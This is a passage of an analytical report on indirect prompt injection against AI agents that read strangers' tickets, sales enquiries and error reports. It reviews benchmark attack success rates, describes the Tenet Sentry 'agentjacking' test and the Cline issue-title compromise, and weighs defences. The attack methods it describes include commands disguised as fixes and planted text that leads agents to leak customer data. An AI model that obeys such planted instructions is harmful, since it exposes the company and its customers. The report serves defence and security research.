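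Readers can also mistake a demonstration for an actual theft. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), a machine-written entry in its AI incident monitor, describes the flaws Capsule found as exploited in practice. But CSO Online reports only tests by researchers, and Microsoft's data, as STAR Labs reproduces it, lists ShareLeak as not exploited. Using the number of entries in such a database to estimate how often criminals use these attacks would count researchers' work as crime.

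The reports also contain almost no information on how often the attacks fail. If a planted text has a 1% chance of working each time, a researcher who tries it 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success, and a recording of that success would look the same as one of an attack that always works. Researchers normally reword the text between attempts, so the final version may be far more reliable than the early ones, but a single recording can't show whether it is. Failures on other products are even less visible, because a security company that attacks an agent for a month without success has little to announce. To estimate how likely an agent is to follow instructions in a stranger's text, researchers would have to choose the agents and planted texts in advance and publish every result.

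## Controlled tests of how often agents obey planted instructions

Researchers who run controlled tests count failed attacks as well as successful ones. They usually build a simulated workplace with a mailbox, records and tools for searching and sending. They give the agent a legitimate task, such as changing a customer's booking, and plant an instruction in something the agent has to read to complete the task. A program or another language model then checks whether the agent finished the task and whether it obeyed the planted instruction. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with simulated email, banking and travel tasks, helped make this design standard.

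### What counts as a success

Researchers mainly measure the *attack success rate*, the share of tests in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. They score the legitimate task separately, because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack. *DoomArena* (2025), a test framework from ServiceNow, also measures a "stealth rate", the share of tasks in which the attack succeeded and the agent still finished its proper work. This is the worst result for a company, because an employee who gets the answer she asked for has little reason to investigate. DoomArena's case study included agents that handled airline reservations and retail orders, but they ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old.

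Researchers also have to decide how closely the agent must do what the attacker wanted for an attack to count as a success. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) gives 0.4 points if the agent calls the right tool and up to 0.6 for the details it passes to the tool, and requires a score above 0.99. Suppose an attacker wants a customer list emailed to his address, and the email tool takes a recipient and a text. Each is worth up to 0.3 points, with 0.03 for including it and up to 0.27 for how closely it matches the target. If the agent gets the recipient right but its text is only 90% similar to the target, the total is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.273 = 0.973. The attack counts as a failure, even though the company would have lost most of its list.

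*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) uses a broader rule and counts an attack as successful if a predefined harmful deviation appears in anything the agent does or writes. A language model judges free-text outcomes. Human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with the automatic scores 97.2% of the time. That is accurate enough to compare agents that obey 10% and 40% of attacks, but if the error rate were similar in a test of an agent that obeys 0.2%, the errors could outnumber the real successes.

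A rate is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts behind it. In a browser test published in September 2026, Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Its model Claude Fable 5.1, without additional safeguards, obeyed 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64%), and at least one attempt worked in 10 scenarios (9%). If every attempt had independently had the same chance of success, at least one would have worked in about 23% of scenarios, but the successes were clustered, averaging about three in each of the 10 vulnerable scenarios.

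### Tests that resemble support and sales work

Few tests resemble the work of an agent that reads tickets or sales leads. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tests customer-service agents in several kinds of business against attackers who want to profit from them. Attacks succeeded most often against airline support, at about 56% on average across the models and types of attack. Under the same scoring, the rate was several times lower in some other businesses, so an individual company could learn little from a single average for customer service.

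The attacker in these tests is presumably the customer the agent is serving, and the agent is supposed to grant some of that customer's requests. The 56% figure is therefore better evidence about strangers who talk an agent into an undeserved refund than about strangers who hide instructions in a sales enquiry for an employee's agent to find.

Salesforce's *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) simulates a wider range of CRM work, including sales to both businesses and consumers. It tests whether agents recognise requests that could disclose confidential data. The researchers planted no instructions, so their results are not attack success rates. Recognising such requests still matters, because an agent that considered who might receive its answer would have had a reason to refuse the request in ForcedLeak, even if it believed the request was genuine.

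In most tests, the planted text is recognisably a command unrelated to the user's task. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried to avoid this when they specified test emails about subjects such as customer-support escalations, IT access requests and unpaid invoices. Each attack had to match a harmless email in tone and structure, differ from it by no more than 15 words, and not mention models, prompts or instructions. They wanted the emails to deceive a careful human reader. A support mailbox could plausibly receive such a message, and staff who found it later might not recognise it as an attack.

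*Beyond Instruction Override* also focuses on attacks that change how an agent carries out the user's own task. It keeps the task, the attacker, the location of the planted text and the harmful outcome the same, and varies only the reason the text gives for the wrong decision. It includes 1,343 attacks that each use one kind of reason, and others that combine several. This design lets researchers find out which kinds of reason persuade an agent, because the effect of the wording isn't mixed with the effect of a different task.

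### What thousands of human attackers achieved

The largest tests have been public competitions in which anyone could write attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one with almost 2,000 participants, about 1.8 million attempts and 22 models. Direct attacks by users succeeded 5.7% of the time on average, compared with 27.1% for indirect attacks, in which participants put their instructions in outside content, as a stranger does with a form. The success rate was 29.8% for indirect attacks aimed at confidential information and 36.8% for those aimed at making an agent do something forbidden. Developers may have spent more effort training models to refuse harmful users than to treat tool output as untrusted, though the indirect tasks could also have been easier.

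The organisers then selected a subset of the attacks and tried them repeatedly. The success rate came close to 100% within ten attempts for most models. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. The contest rewarded successful attacks, so these figures apply to a well-prepared attacker rather than the average person who types something hostile into a form.

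*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a later competition that covered only indirect attacks. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios in which agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Every model obeyed some of the attempts, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker would thus have needed about 17 times as many attempts to succeed against the best model as against the worst. A company that buys a finished sales agent may not know which model it uses.

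The success rates in the two competitions, 27.1% for indirect attacks in 2025 and 3.2% (8,648 successes) in the later one, are hard to compare because the organisers seem to have calculated them differently. The 2025 competition recorded just over 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, which is 3.4%, yet the published average for all attacks was 12.7%, so the organisers must have averaged over something other than single attempts. If indirect attacks beat the average by the same factor when counted by attempts, about 7% of them succeeded in 2025. The improvement would then be roughly twofold rather than more than eightfold, assuming the tasks were equally difficult.

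The measured rate depends as much on the choice of attacks as on the choice of model. Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed planted instructions in 0.5% of attempts in the competition, but in 4.7% of single attempts in the Gray Swan benchmark mentioned earlier, which used very strong attacks. The competition figure includes competitors' clumsy early attempts. A criminal who copied a proven text would skip those, so the benchmark figure is probably a better guide to his chances of success.

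### Results for recent models

AI companies now train their models to resist planted instructions and report the results in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results against GPT-Red, an attacking model OpenAI uses to write injections automatically, and against a set of attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions. Anthropic also reports a Gray Swan test, but with a smaller set of attacks, so the two companies' Gray Swan figures are not directly comparable. The table also includes the four models in Anthropic's browser test, all without additional safeguards.

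| Model | Test | Success per attempt | Success within several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 3.77% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 0.21% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | – | 27.0% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | – | 8.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, smaller set | – | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, smaller set | – | 2.0% within 15 |
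| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's browser test | 6.04% | 16% within 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's browser test | 2.64% | 9% within 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test | 2.09% | 6% within 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic's browser test | 0.28% | 2% within 10 |

Astra's failure rate was about an eighteenth of its predecessor's against GPT-Red, but about a third in the Gray Swan test. The smaller improvement is probably the better guide to how well Astra would resist an outside attacker. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and extended the method for Astra, so the GPT-Red tests partly measure how well a model resists attacks like those used in its training. Even 15 independent attempts at 0.21% each would give only about a 3% chance of at least one success, well below the 8.5% in the Gray Swan test. That test used a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so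 the model alone might have done worse.

Indirect attacks still succeed more often than direct ones, as they did in the 2025 competition. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. The related models Terra and Luna failed on slightly fewer indirect attacks, 3.32% and 2.94%. A company that tested its agent only by typing hostile messages into the chat window would therefore get a misleadingly good result.

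Anthropic's browser test shows another way a rate for a named model can mislead. Fable 5.1 hands some requests that touch on hacking or biology to older Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 took over in about 120 attempts (11%), and 20 of the 29 successful attacks worked on it. Fable 5.1 itself obeyed only eight of roughly 920 attempts, or under 1%. Opus 4.8 obeyed about one in six, though the attempts it received may have been unusually hard to resist. If a company's agent switches between models to save money or for safety, an attacker may need to deceive only the weakest of them.

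Opus 5 also did worse in this test than in the earlier browser test that The Decoder reported, in which it resisted every attack. Without safeguards, it obeyed the planted instructions at least once in 7 of the 110 scenarios. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, the attacks failed in all 110, so the earlier perfect result may be partly due to the software around the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

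Google publishes less, and VentureBeat found that the company's model card for Gemini 3 lists prompt injection as a mitigated risk but gives no success rate. It found no rates in Meta's cards either. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that training Gemini 2.5 on planted instructions had significantly lowered the attack success rate, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro came last in the competition that He and Zharmagambetov describe. In the Gray Swan benchmark of late 2025, according to The Decoder, attacks on rivals of Opus 4.5 such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time. No comparable figure for Gemini 4 appears to be public, so companies whose agents run on it have to test it themselves.

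OpenAI also tested agents in simulated workplace software for email, project management and sales. It made the tasks difficult with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Under the default confirmation rules, Astra disclosed data improperly in 4.5% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 8.8%. These figures suggest that an agent in a sales department will sometimes send information to the wrong person by mistake, though they are not attack success rates. A stranger may be able to get information by sending a confusing enough enquiry, without giving the agent a command.

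### How far the rates have fallen since 2025

No published test has run the same attacks on both 2025 models and the newest ones, so the best evidence comes from comparing successive models within one test. In the Gray Swan tests, the rate of success within 15 attempts fell by about two thirds from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and by slightly less from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within ten attempts 33.6% of the time on Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on Opus 5 in mid-2026. The attacks differed, so the implied 17-fold fall is only a rough guide. The success rate has probably fallen around tenfold for the best models, but nobody has shown such a fall for the agents that most companies use.

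Newer models can be less resistant to planted instructions than older ones. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's robustness score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking injected instructions than earlier versions, and criticised Anthropic for placing this result beneath a reassuring headline. In Anthropic's later browser test, Fable 5 obeyed more than 20 times as many injection attempts as Sonnet 5. Upgrading an agent's model can therefore make the agent easier to attack, so a company would need to repeat its tests after each upgrade.

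### From simulated offices to real forms

The tests suggest that when a leading model of autumn 2026 reads a skilled attacker's text, the attack succeeds in about 0.2% to 3% of attempts. The rate for a real sales form could be higher or lower, because the tests differ from one in several ways.

A fixed set of attacks tends to understate the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. Anthropic developed the attacks in its browser test against the older Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused them on newer models, which may have weaknesses that those attacks miss. He and Zharmagambetov released 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, but on none of the closed models. A test that used only those attacks would have given every closed model a perfect score. Attacks do sometimes work across models, as the 2025 competition showed, but a low success rate for old attacks is weak evidence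 that a model will resist new ones.

Researchers also test agents against attackers that adapt. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), a model writes the text around the attacker's goal, receives the results from every test scenario, and revises the text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's adaptive attacker, which had similar advantages, eventually succeeded in nearly every scenario. A stranger filling in a web form gets far less feedback, so his chances of success are probably better than a fixed text's but worse than an adaptive attacker's. They would be closer to the adaptive attacker's against an agent that answers emails by itself, as Zenity's attack on the customer-service mailbox showed.

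Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which the attacker doesn't know what the user and the assistant have already discussed, so a single planted text has to extract private information from many different conversations. A stranger who submits a lead has a similar limitation, because they can't know what the employee will ask the agent about it.

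Other features of the tests make the danger look greater than it is. Anthropic chose scenarios in which the model always encountered the planted text. At a company, an employee may delete the submission, or the agent may read only its subject line. The chance that a submission does harm is the chance that the agent reads the instructions, multiplied by the chance that it then obeys them and by the chance that it has the tools and access to carry them out. If an agent reads half of all submissions in full, obeys 2% of the attacks it reads, and could send data out in one case out of five, the chance of harm from an attack is 0.2%. A simulated office may also lack the filters and approval steps of a finished product.

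No published study appears to have tested planted text in real form fields, with their length limits and the delay before an employee asks about the record. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian specified emails of at least 80 words, or roughly 500 characters. An email that long would fit easily into the Web-to-Lead description field but not into the 255-character subject line that Einstein read. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, the attacker could add up to 500 characters before even stating its goal. Results for texts of this length can't show how much protection a short field gives.

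*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* also leaves out any delay between reading the planted text and acting on it, because it scores only the model's next turn. It would have counted Prompt Mines, which took effect when the employee asked a second question, as a failed attack. A test that scores a single reading would also miss a text that fails the first time an agent reads the lead but works the next time.

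## Exposure and real attacks in deployed systems

Controlled tests can estimate how often an agent obeys planted text, but they can't show how many companies let an agent read text from strangers or whether anyone has stolen data this way. Security companies have counted systems that outsiders can find, and one has tried a related attack on real organisations. At least one software company has suffered a compromise that very probably began in its public issue tracker.

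### Portals and agents that outsiders can find

Waizel and colleagues found "many" companies' Atlassian service portals through an ordinary web search, but they gave no count and did not describe testing any of the portals. Some portals may accept requests only from invited customers, and some of the companies may not use AI on their tickets. The search shows that an attacker can easily list companies to try, but it does not show how many of them are vulnerable.

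In a press release for the Black Hat conference, Zenity (2025) said it had found over 3,000 Copilot Studio agents "in the wild" that could reveal their internal tools. Mitchell gives the figure as over 3,500. Zenity did not explain in the press release how it counted them, but Zenity Labs' *Agentic Recon* describes a method that probably produced the figure. Each Copilot Studio agent has a web address that follows a predictable pattern. The researchers generated likely addresses, requested each one, and could tell from the response whether an agent existed there and whether it required a login. They found tens of thousands of agents this way. In the conference talk *Total Recon*, Zenity researchers Efrat and Ben Chaim (2026) reported a similar total across several platforms, with thousands of agents requiring no login.

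Guessing addresses can undercount agents because it misses those with unusual names or settings. It can also overcount by including agents that nobody relies on, since it searches the default workspace that every Microsoft customer has, which employees often use for experiments.

An agent can reveal its tools without exposing any data. As in Zenity's mailbox test, the agent would also have to follow the attacker's instructions and have records worth stealing for a theft to occur. Zenity Labs accepts that a publicly reachable agent is not by itself evidence of a vulnerability. Some agents did expose more than their tools, and the researchers found a confidential document from a Fortune 500 company in one of them.

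The count also covers agents that a stranger can chat with on a web page. Some of them may also read a mailbox or a form, but Zenity does not say how many. The figure is becoming dated, because Microsoft has since made a login the default for new agents. Customers can still choose weaker settings, and Microsoft (2026) wrote in February that it repeatedly sees agents that customers have shared too broadly, left open without a login or given excessive privileges. Microsoft can observe its customers' settings directly, so this evidence does not depend on guessed addresses.

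None of these counts measures how many companies let an agent process tickets or sales leads, which is needed to judge the overall danger. Vendors such as Salesforce and Atlassian could probably work it out from their records of which features customers have turned on.

### Fake error reports sent to real organisations

Tenet Security, a company that specialises in protecting AI agents, tested a related channel on real organisations. The company's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) describes an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. A website's code contains a public key so that visitors' browsers can send these reports. Sentry tells customers that publishing the key is safe because it lets people send reports but not read them. Anyone who copies the key can therefore send a false report.

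Many developers use agents that can read Sentry's error reports through an MCP server. Tenet wrote a report that looked like an ordinary error and included a "Resolution" section, formatted like Sentry's own advice, with a command to run. When a developer asked an agent to fix unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report and ran the command with the developer's permissions. The command installed a test package that Tenet controlled. A criminal's package could have stolen passwords and access keys from the same computer.

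Three figures from this test circulated widely, and they measure different things. Two are in Tenet's own summary, which lists 2,388 exposed organisations and more than 100 agents that acted on a false report. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* explains that the 2,388 organisations had valid keys that an outsider could use to send reports. That figure is a more careful count of open channels than the count of service portals.

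The second figure is the most valuable because it concerns agents that real organisations had set up. Tenet reports that agents ran its code at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Hackread's *Agentjacking* puts the number at more than 100 and says that one was a technology company worth about $250 billion. Tenet calls the work "controlled testing", but given where the agents ran, "controlled" seems to refer to the test package and not to the setting. Neither Hackread nor Infosecurity Magazine says whether the organisations had agreed to take part.

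The third figure is an 85% success rate, which Infosecurity Magazine reports for popular coding agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The magazine does not report how many attempts Tenet made or what counted as an attempt. If Tenet had sent a false report to all 2,388 exposed organisations, success at just over 100 of them would be a rate of about 4%. The 85% therefore cannot be the chance that a report sent to an exposed organisation will work, unless Tenet sent reports to only a small fraction of them. Both percentages could be correct if 85% of the agents that read the report obeyed it, but at most organisations no agent read it.

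Even so, Tenet's 85% is far above the 0.2% to 3% rate at which leading models followed skilled attackers' instructions in controlled tests. The task probably explains part of the difference, because Tenet's command looked like the solution the developer had requested. Running a command is also a normal way to repair software, which made the attack harder to recognize. According to Infosecurity Magazine, agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Tenet may also have refined its report before measuring the rate.

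Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June, six days before publishing. Hackread, citing Tenet, reports that Sentry responded with a filter that blocks only the particular text used in the test. Tenet says a broader fix by Sentry would be difficult because the fault lies in the agents. It was unclear in June whether any real attacker had used the technique, according to CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack*.

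Much of this also applies to helpdesk tickets, because a company again accepts text from strangers, stores it, and lets an employee's agent read it during routine work. Tenet's test is good evidence that real organisations connect agents to such channels and give them enough power to do damage, but weaker evidence of how often a sales or support agent would follow injected instructions. A sales agent that can only search records and draft emails cannot install a package. An attacker would also find it harder to disguise a request for other customers' details as part of answering an enquiry than to disguise a command as a fix for an error. Support staff also read many tickets themselves, while a developer may leave an error report entirely to the agent.

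In August 2026, Tenet estimated that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable to a related attack, in which a company's own agents reroute its email and web traffic around its firewall. The estimate, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, does not mean that anyone has attacked these companies.

### The compromise of Cline

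Cline is an open-source AI coding tool whose makers have celebrated 5 million installations. Its users report faults as "issues" on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and anyone with a GitHub account can open one. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent to sort new issues and write first responses. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how a stranger could take control of that agent.

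The agent started automatically whenever someone opened an issue. The software inserted the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands on its machine. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the agent had few permissions on GitHub and could not change the source code. But it shared a cache of reusable files with the job that published Cline's nightly test version. An attacker who ran commands through the agent could replace files in the cache and wait for the publishing job to load them. That job held the secret tokens for releasing the test version, which also worked for the official version. Someone who reviewed only the agent's permissions could easily have missed this route.

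Khan tested the planted title on a copy of Cline's repository, and the agent obeyed every time, though he does not say how many attempts he made. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the public competition limited to indirect attacks. A low average attack success rate in a test therefore gives little protection against one well-chosen text. Khan's title presented installing a package as preparation for the agent's normal work and told the agent to carry on sorting afterwards, so obeying did not conflict with its task.

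Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, followed up several times without getting a useful answer, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. It then tried to revoke its publishing tokens, but deleted the wrong one for npm, a service that distributes software packages. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan they had working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything. On 17 February, somebody used the remaining npm token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program.

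For about eight hours, anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent they had not asked for. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of 4,000 downloads. The number of affected machines may differ from the headline's 4,000, because one machine can download a package more than once. Cline reported no evidence that users' data had been exposed, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026).

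#### Whether the agent was the way in

Michael Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) shows that the attack began before Khan made the flaw public. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives the usual account instead, that an unknown person exploited the flaw eight days after Khan published. Bargury, of Zenity, searched a public archive of GitHub activity and found that somebody had opened an issue with a planted title on 28 January, 12 days before publication. Its text closely matched Khan's tests, which were in a public repository and seem to have helped the attacker. Bargury concludes that the attacker had probably been watching Khan's work.

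The evidence that this issue led to the stolen token is strong but circumstantial. Khan found signs of tampering with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, a few days after the issue appeared. He calls the sorting agent "the most obvious path" but says he cannot be sure. Cline's post-mortem explains how an attacker could have used the agent and confirms that an outsider misused the token, but does not state that the token was stolen through the agent. Neither Khan nor Bargury has published a log that shows Cline's own agent following the instruction in the planted title. The attacker could have got in another way, but that route would have to fit the same dates and leave the same traces in the cache.

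Bargury believes the attacker was a bug hunter, someone who looks for flaws to earn rewards or recognition. The altered program contained no malware, and a day earlier the same account had targeted a test repository in which the software company New Relic invited people to look for flaws. If Bargury is right, the incident does not show that criminals are profiting from such attacks. But it was more than a demonstration, because the attacker acted without Cline's permission and changed software on other people's computers. The same method could have installed malware.

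Cline's issue tracker worked much like an open helpdesk whose tickets start an agent automatically. The planted issue title was only about 240 characters long, so it would have fitted into the 255-character subject line of a Salesforce case. It was short because it pointed to a program stored elsewhere, which carried out the rest of the attack. This works only on an agent that can run commands or open web pages. With any other agent, the attacker has to fit all the instructions into the submission.

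### Evidence of criminal use

Security companies also look for planted instructions in the text that their customers' AI systems process. In July 2026, one such company, Check Point, reported that its detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May and approached 1% of all prompts it observed, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026).

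A rise that large suggests that more people are trying the technique. But a detection doesn't mean that data was stolen, and some detections will be researchers' tests or harmless messages. The increase could also come partly from agents reading more outside text than before, or from Check Point making its detector more sensitive. An overall rate also doesn't show how many attempts came through forms and tickets.

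*AGENTS.md in Downloads*, by the security engineer Marc David (2026), describes a later case in which investigators found the planted text itself. Forever Security reported on 22 October that it had found a file of instructions for AI agents in a customer's Downloads folder. The file told a coding agent to install a package already known to be malicious, and the firm says it stopped the agent before any code ran. The choice of package makes the file's author more likely to be a criminal than a researcher. Forever Security could not determine how the file had reached the folder, and there is no sign that it came through a form or ticket.

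In their disclosures, Cato, Noma, Capsule and Zenity do not confirm any case of a criminal stealing company data through a helpdesk ticket or sales enquiry form. When Zenity published its demonstrations in 2025, its chief executive said that attackers were "already exploiting these systems in production", but he named no case. Microsoft lists CVE-2026-21520, the flaw behind ShareLeak, as not exploited. This is useful evidence because Microsoft runs the service and can examine activity that outsiders cannot. But it means only that Microsoft knew of no attack when it made the entry, and it covers one flaw in one product.

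The lack of confirmed cases may be because criminals have had little reason to try these attacks. An attacker with a stolen password can get into a CRM without having to guess what an agent will do, and many companies may not yet have given their agents enough access to make an attack worthwhile. Victims may also not notice when they are attacked.

### Why a theft could go unnoticed

If the pump company's agent sent its list of prospects to a stranger, the company's records would show that the saleswoman's account had searched the leads and then emailed someone who had made an enquiry, both of which she does every day. Running the agent under its own account would make its actions easier to separate from hers, but to trace the search to the stranger's enquiry, an investigator would also need a record of the text the model had read before each action.

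Ordinary security tools are poorly suited to detecting such a theft. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* explains that they look for signs such as new programs or files, whereas a hijacked agent may appear in the log to be doing routine work. Tenet makes the same point about its Sentry attack, in which "every action in the chain is authorized". But Tenet, which sells an alternative to these tools, overstates the case when it calls the attack invisible to every security control. A company that kept a list of approved software packages could have blocked Tenet's package, and one that counted the records an agent opened could notice it opening 500 leads to answer a question about one. Someone has to set up these checks, however, and Zenity Labs says that many agent platforms still give administrators few ways to monitor agents.

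The Cline incident shows how long a theft can stay hidden. Bargury found that the attacker closed the planted issue about five minutes after opening it and changed its title to "user error". The issue is no longer on GitHub, and Bargury could read the original only because a public archive had a copy. Private helpdesks have no such archive, but a stranger usually cannot delete a lead or ticket after submitting it.

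Cline also checked every release from the period and correctly found nothing unauthorised, but that check could not reveal a stolen token that nobody had used yet. The theft became obvious only when the attacker used the token to publish an altered release. StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, detected the release 14 minutes after it appeared, according to its report in the AI Incident Database. By then the planted issue was almost three weeks old. An attacker who steals a customer list can sell it privately, without any public act that would expose the theft.

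Thefts through forms and tickets could have occurred without any becoming public. Suppose that victims notice and publicise 2% of them, a figure chosen only for illustration. After 50 thefts, there would still be a 36% chance (0.98^50) that none had become public. After 500, the chance would be about 1 in 24,000. At that rate, a lack of public cases would make thousands of thefts very unlikely but would be compatible with dozens.

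## Which defences work for public submissions

A company may never learn that its data was stolen, so it has to rely mainly on preventing theft. It can place defences at the form, in the stored record, in the agent, or at the point where data leaves. The last two are the most dependable, because software can limit what an agent opens or sends without having to judge what a stranger's text means.

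### At the form

Requiring a login lets the company identify senders and block anyone who plants instructions. This suits a support portal for existing customers, but not a sales enquiry form, which must be open to people without accounts. It also fails if an attacker takes over a real customer's account, as in the scenario from Waizel and colleagues.

A login can also determine what the agent may read. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a customer-service chatbot should be unable to open anyone else's data during a customer's session. A company could do the same for tickets by giving the agent the access of the customer who filed the ticket, not that of the engineer handling it. Even if the ticket contained planted instructions, the agent could then open only what that customer could already see.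 However, it could no longer help the engineer with tasks that need wider access, such as finding similar tickets from other customers.

Rate limits reduce the number of attempts. If each submission has a 0.5% chance of success, cutting an attacker from 200 submissions to ten lowers the chance of at least one success from 63% to about 5%. But an attacker can get around the limit by using many email addresses, and an agent may read one stored submission many times. Length limits help less, because an attacker can split instructions into short pieces, as Zenity did across four subject lines.

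Software can also remove invisible characters, which a model can still read. This has little downside, although some scripts and emoji need a few of these characters. It stops attackers from hiding instructions from staff this way, but doesn't remove visible instructions. Nobody appears to have measured how much any of these controls reduces attacks through real forms.

### In the stored record

The easiest defence is to mark a submission as outside text when passing it to the model, by putting delimiters around it and warning the model not to follow instructions inside them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that a passage's style can affect a model more than its label does.

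A classifier can screen each submission before an agent reads it. The main drawback is false alarms. If one submission in 10,000 is an attack and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, it will flag about 100 honest customers for every attack. Deleting those messages would lose the company sales, so it would have to hold them for a person to read. That delays replies, and the person may release an attack that looks like an ordinary request.

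### In the agent

Attackers who targeted sales forms usually planted text telling the agent to open records unrelated to the enquiry. An agent that can read only the record it is handling cannot do this, even if the text deceives it. This restriction would have stopped the thefts in ForcedLeak, PipeLeak and SalesBleed, but it would also have kept the agent from checking whether the enquirer was already a customer. The limit has to be set in the agent's account or tools, because an instruction to stay within one record is only more text for the agent to weigh against the planted text. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials that cover only the task and the resource it needs.

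Removing the agent's write actions prevents tampering with customers' details and would also have stopped the Jira demonstration, but staff would then have to enter the agent's results themselves.

A company can enforce finer rules with software that checks every tool call. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system, Progent, with a small open-weight model. Average attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%. The same small model wrote Progent's rules, so rules written by people for one narrow job might block less legitimate work.

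Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for choosing among these restrictions. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check. The rule closely resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers harmful changes that send no data out.

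The pump company's agent has all three properties. The company could remove the agent's access to the CRM and let it answer from the public catalogue, or keep the access but only let it draft replies. Restricting its input is difficult because the CRM also contains strangers' text. Even an agent that never handles new enquiries reads untrusted input when it searches old leads. Starting a new session doesn't help if the agent opens the same record again.

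Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that Meta had marked agents as safe when they combine untrusted input with the power to change things. An agent with only those two properties can still do harm, as the risk to Cline's publishing tokens showed. Meta claims only that its rule avoids the most serious consequences, and it warns developers not to treat the rule as sufficient.

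### Where data leaves

A URL allowlist stops an agent from sending data in web addresses, but administrators have to maintain it, and Zenity found a way past Salesforce's version. Turning off automatic image loading in the agent's window blocks the route used in ForcedLeak, even when the allowlist contains a mistake. Employees would only have to choose to load pictures and logos when they wanted to see them. Links and Slack's previews would need separate controls.

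A list of approved recipients works for an agent that writes only to colleagues, but not for one that answers enquiries, because the attacker is the reply's intended recipient. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly argues that even when an agent is confined to a restricted environment, planted text can get data out in a plausible message if the agent may send email at all. The company therefore has to control what a reply contains, for instance with fixed templates in which the agent fills in only the product and the delivery time.

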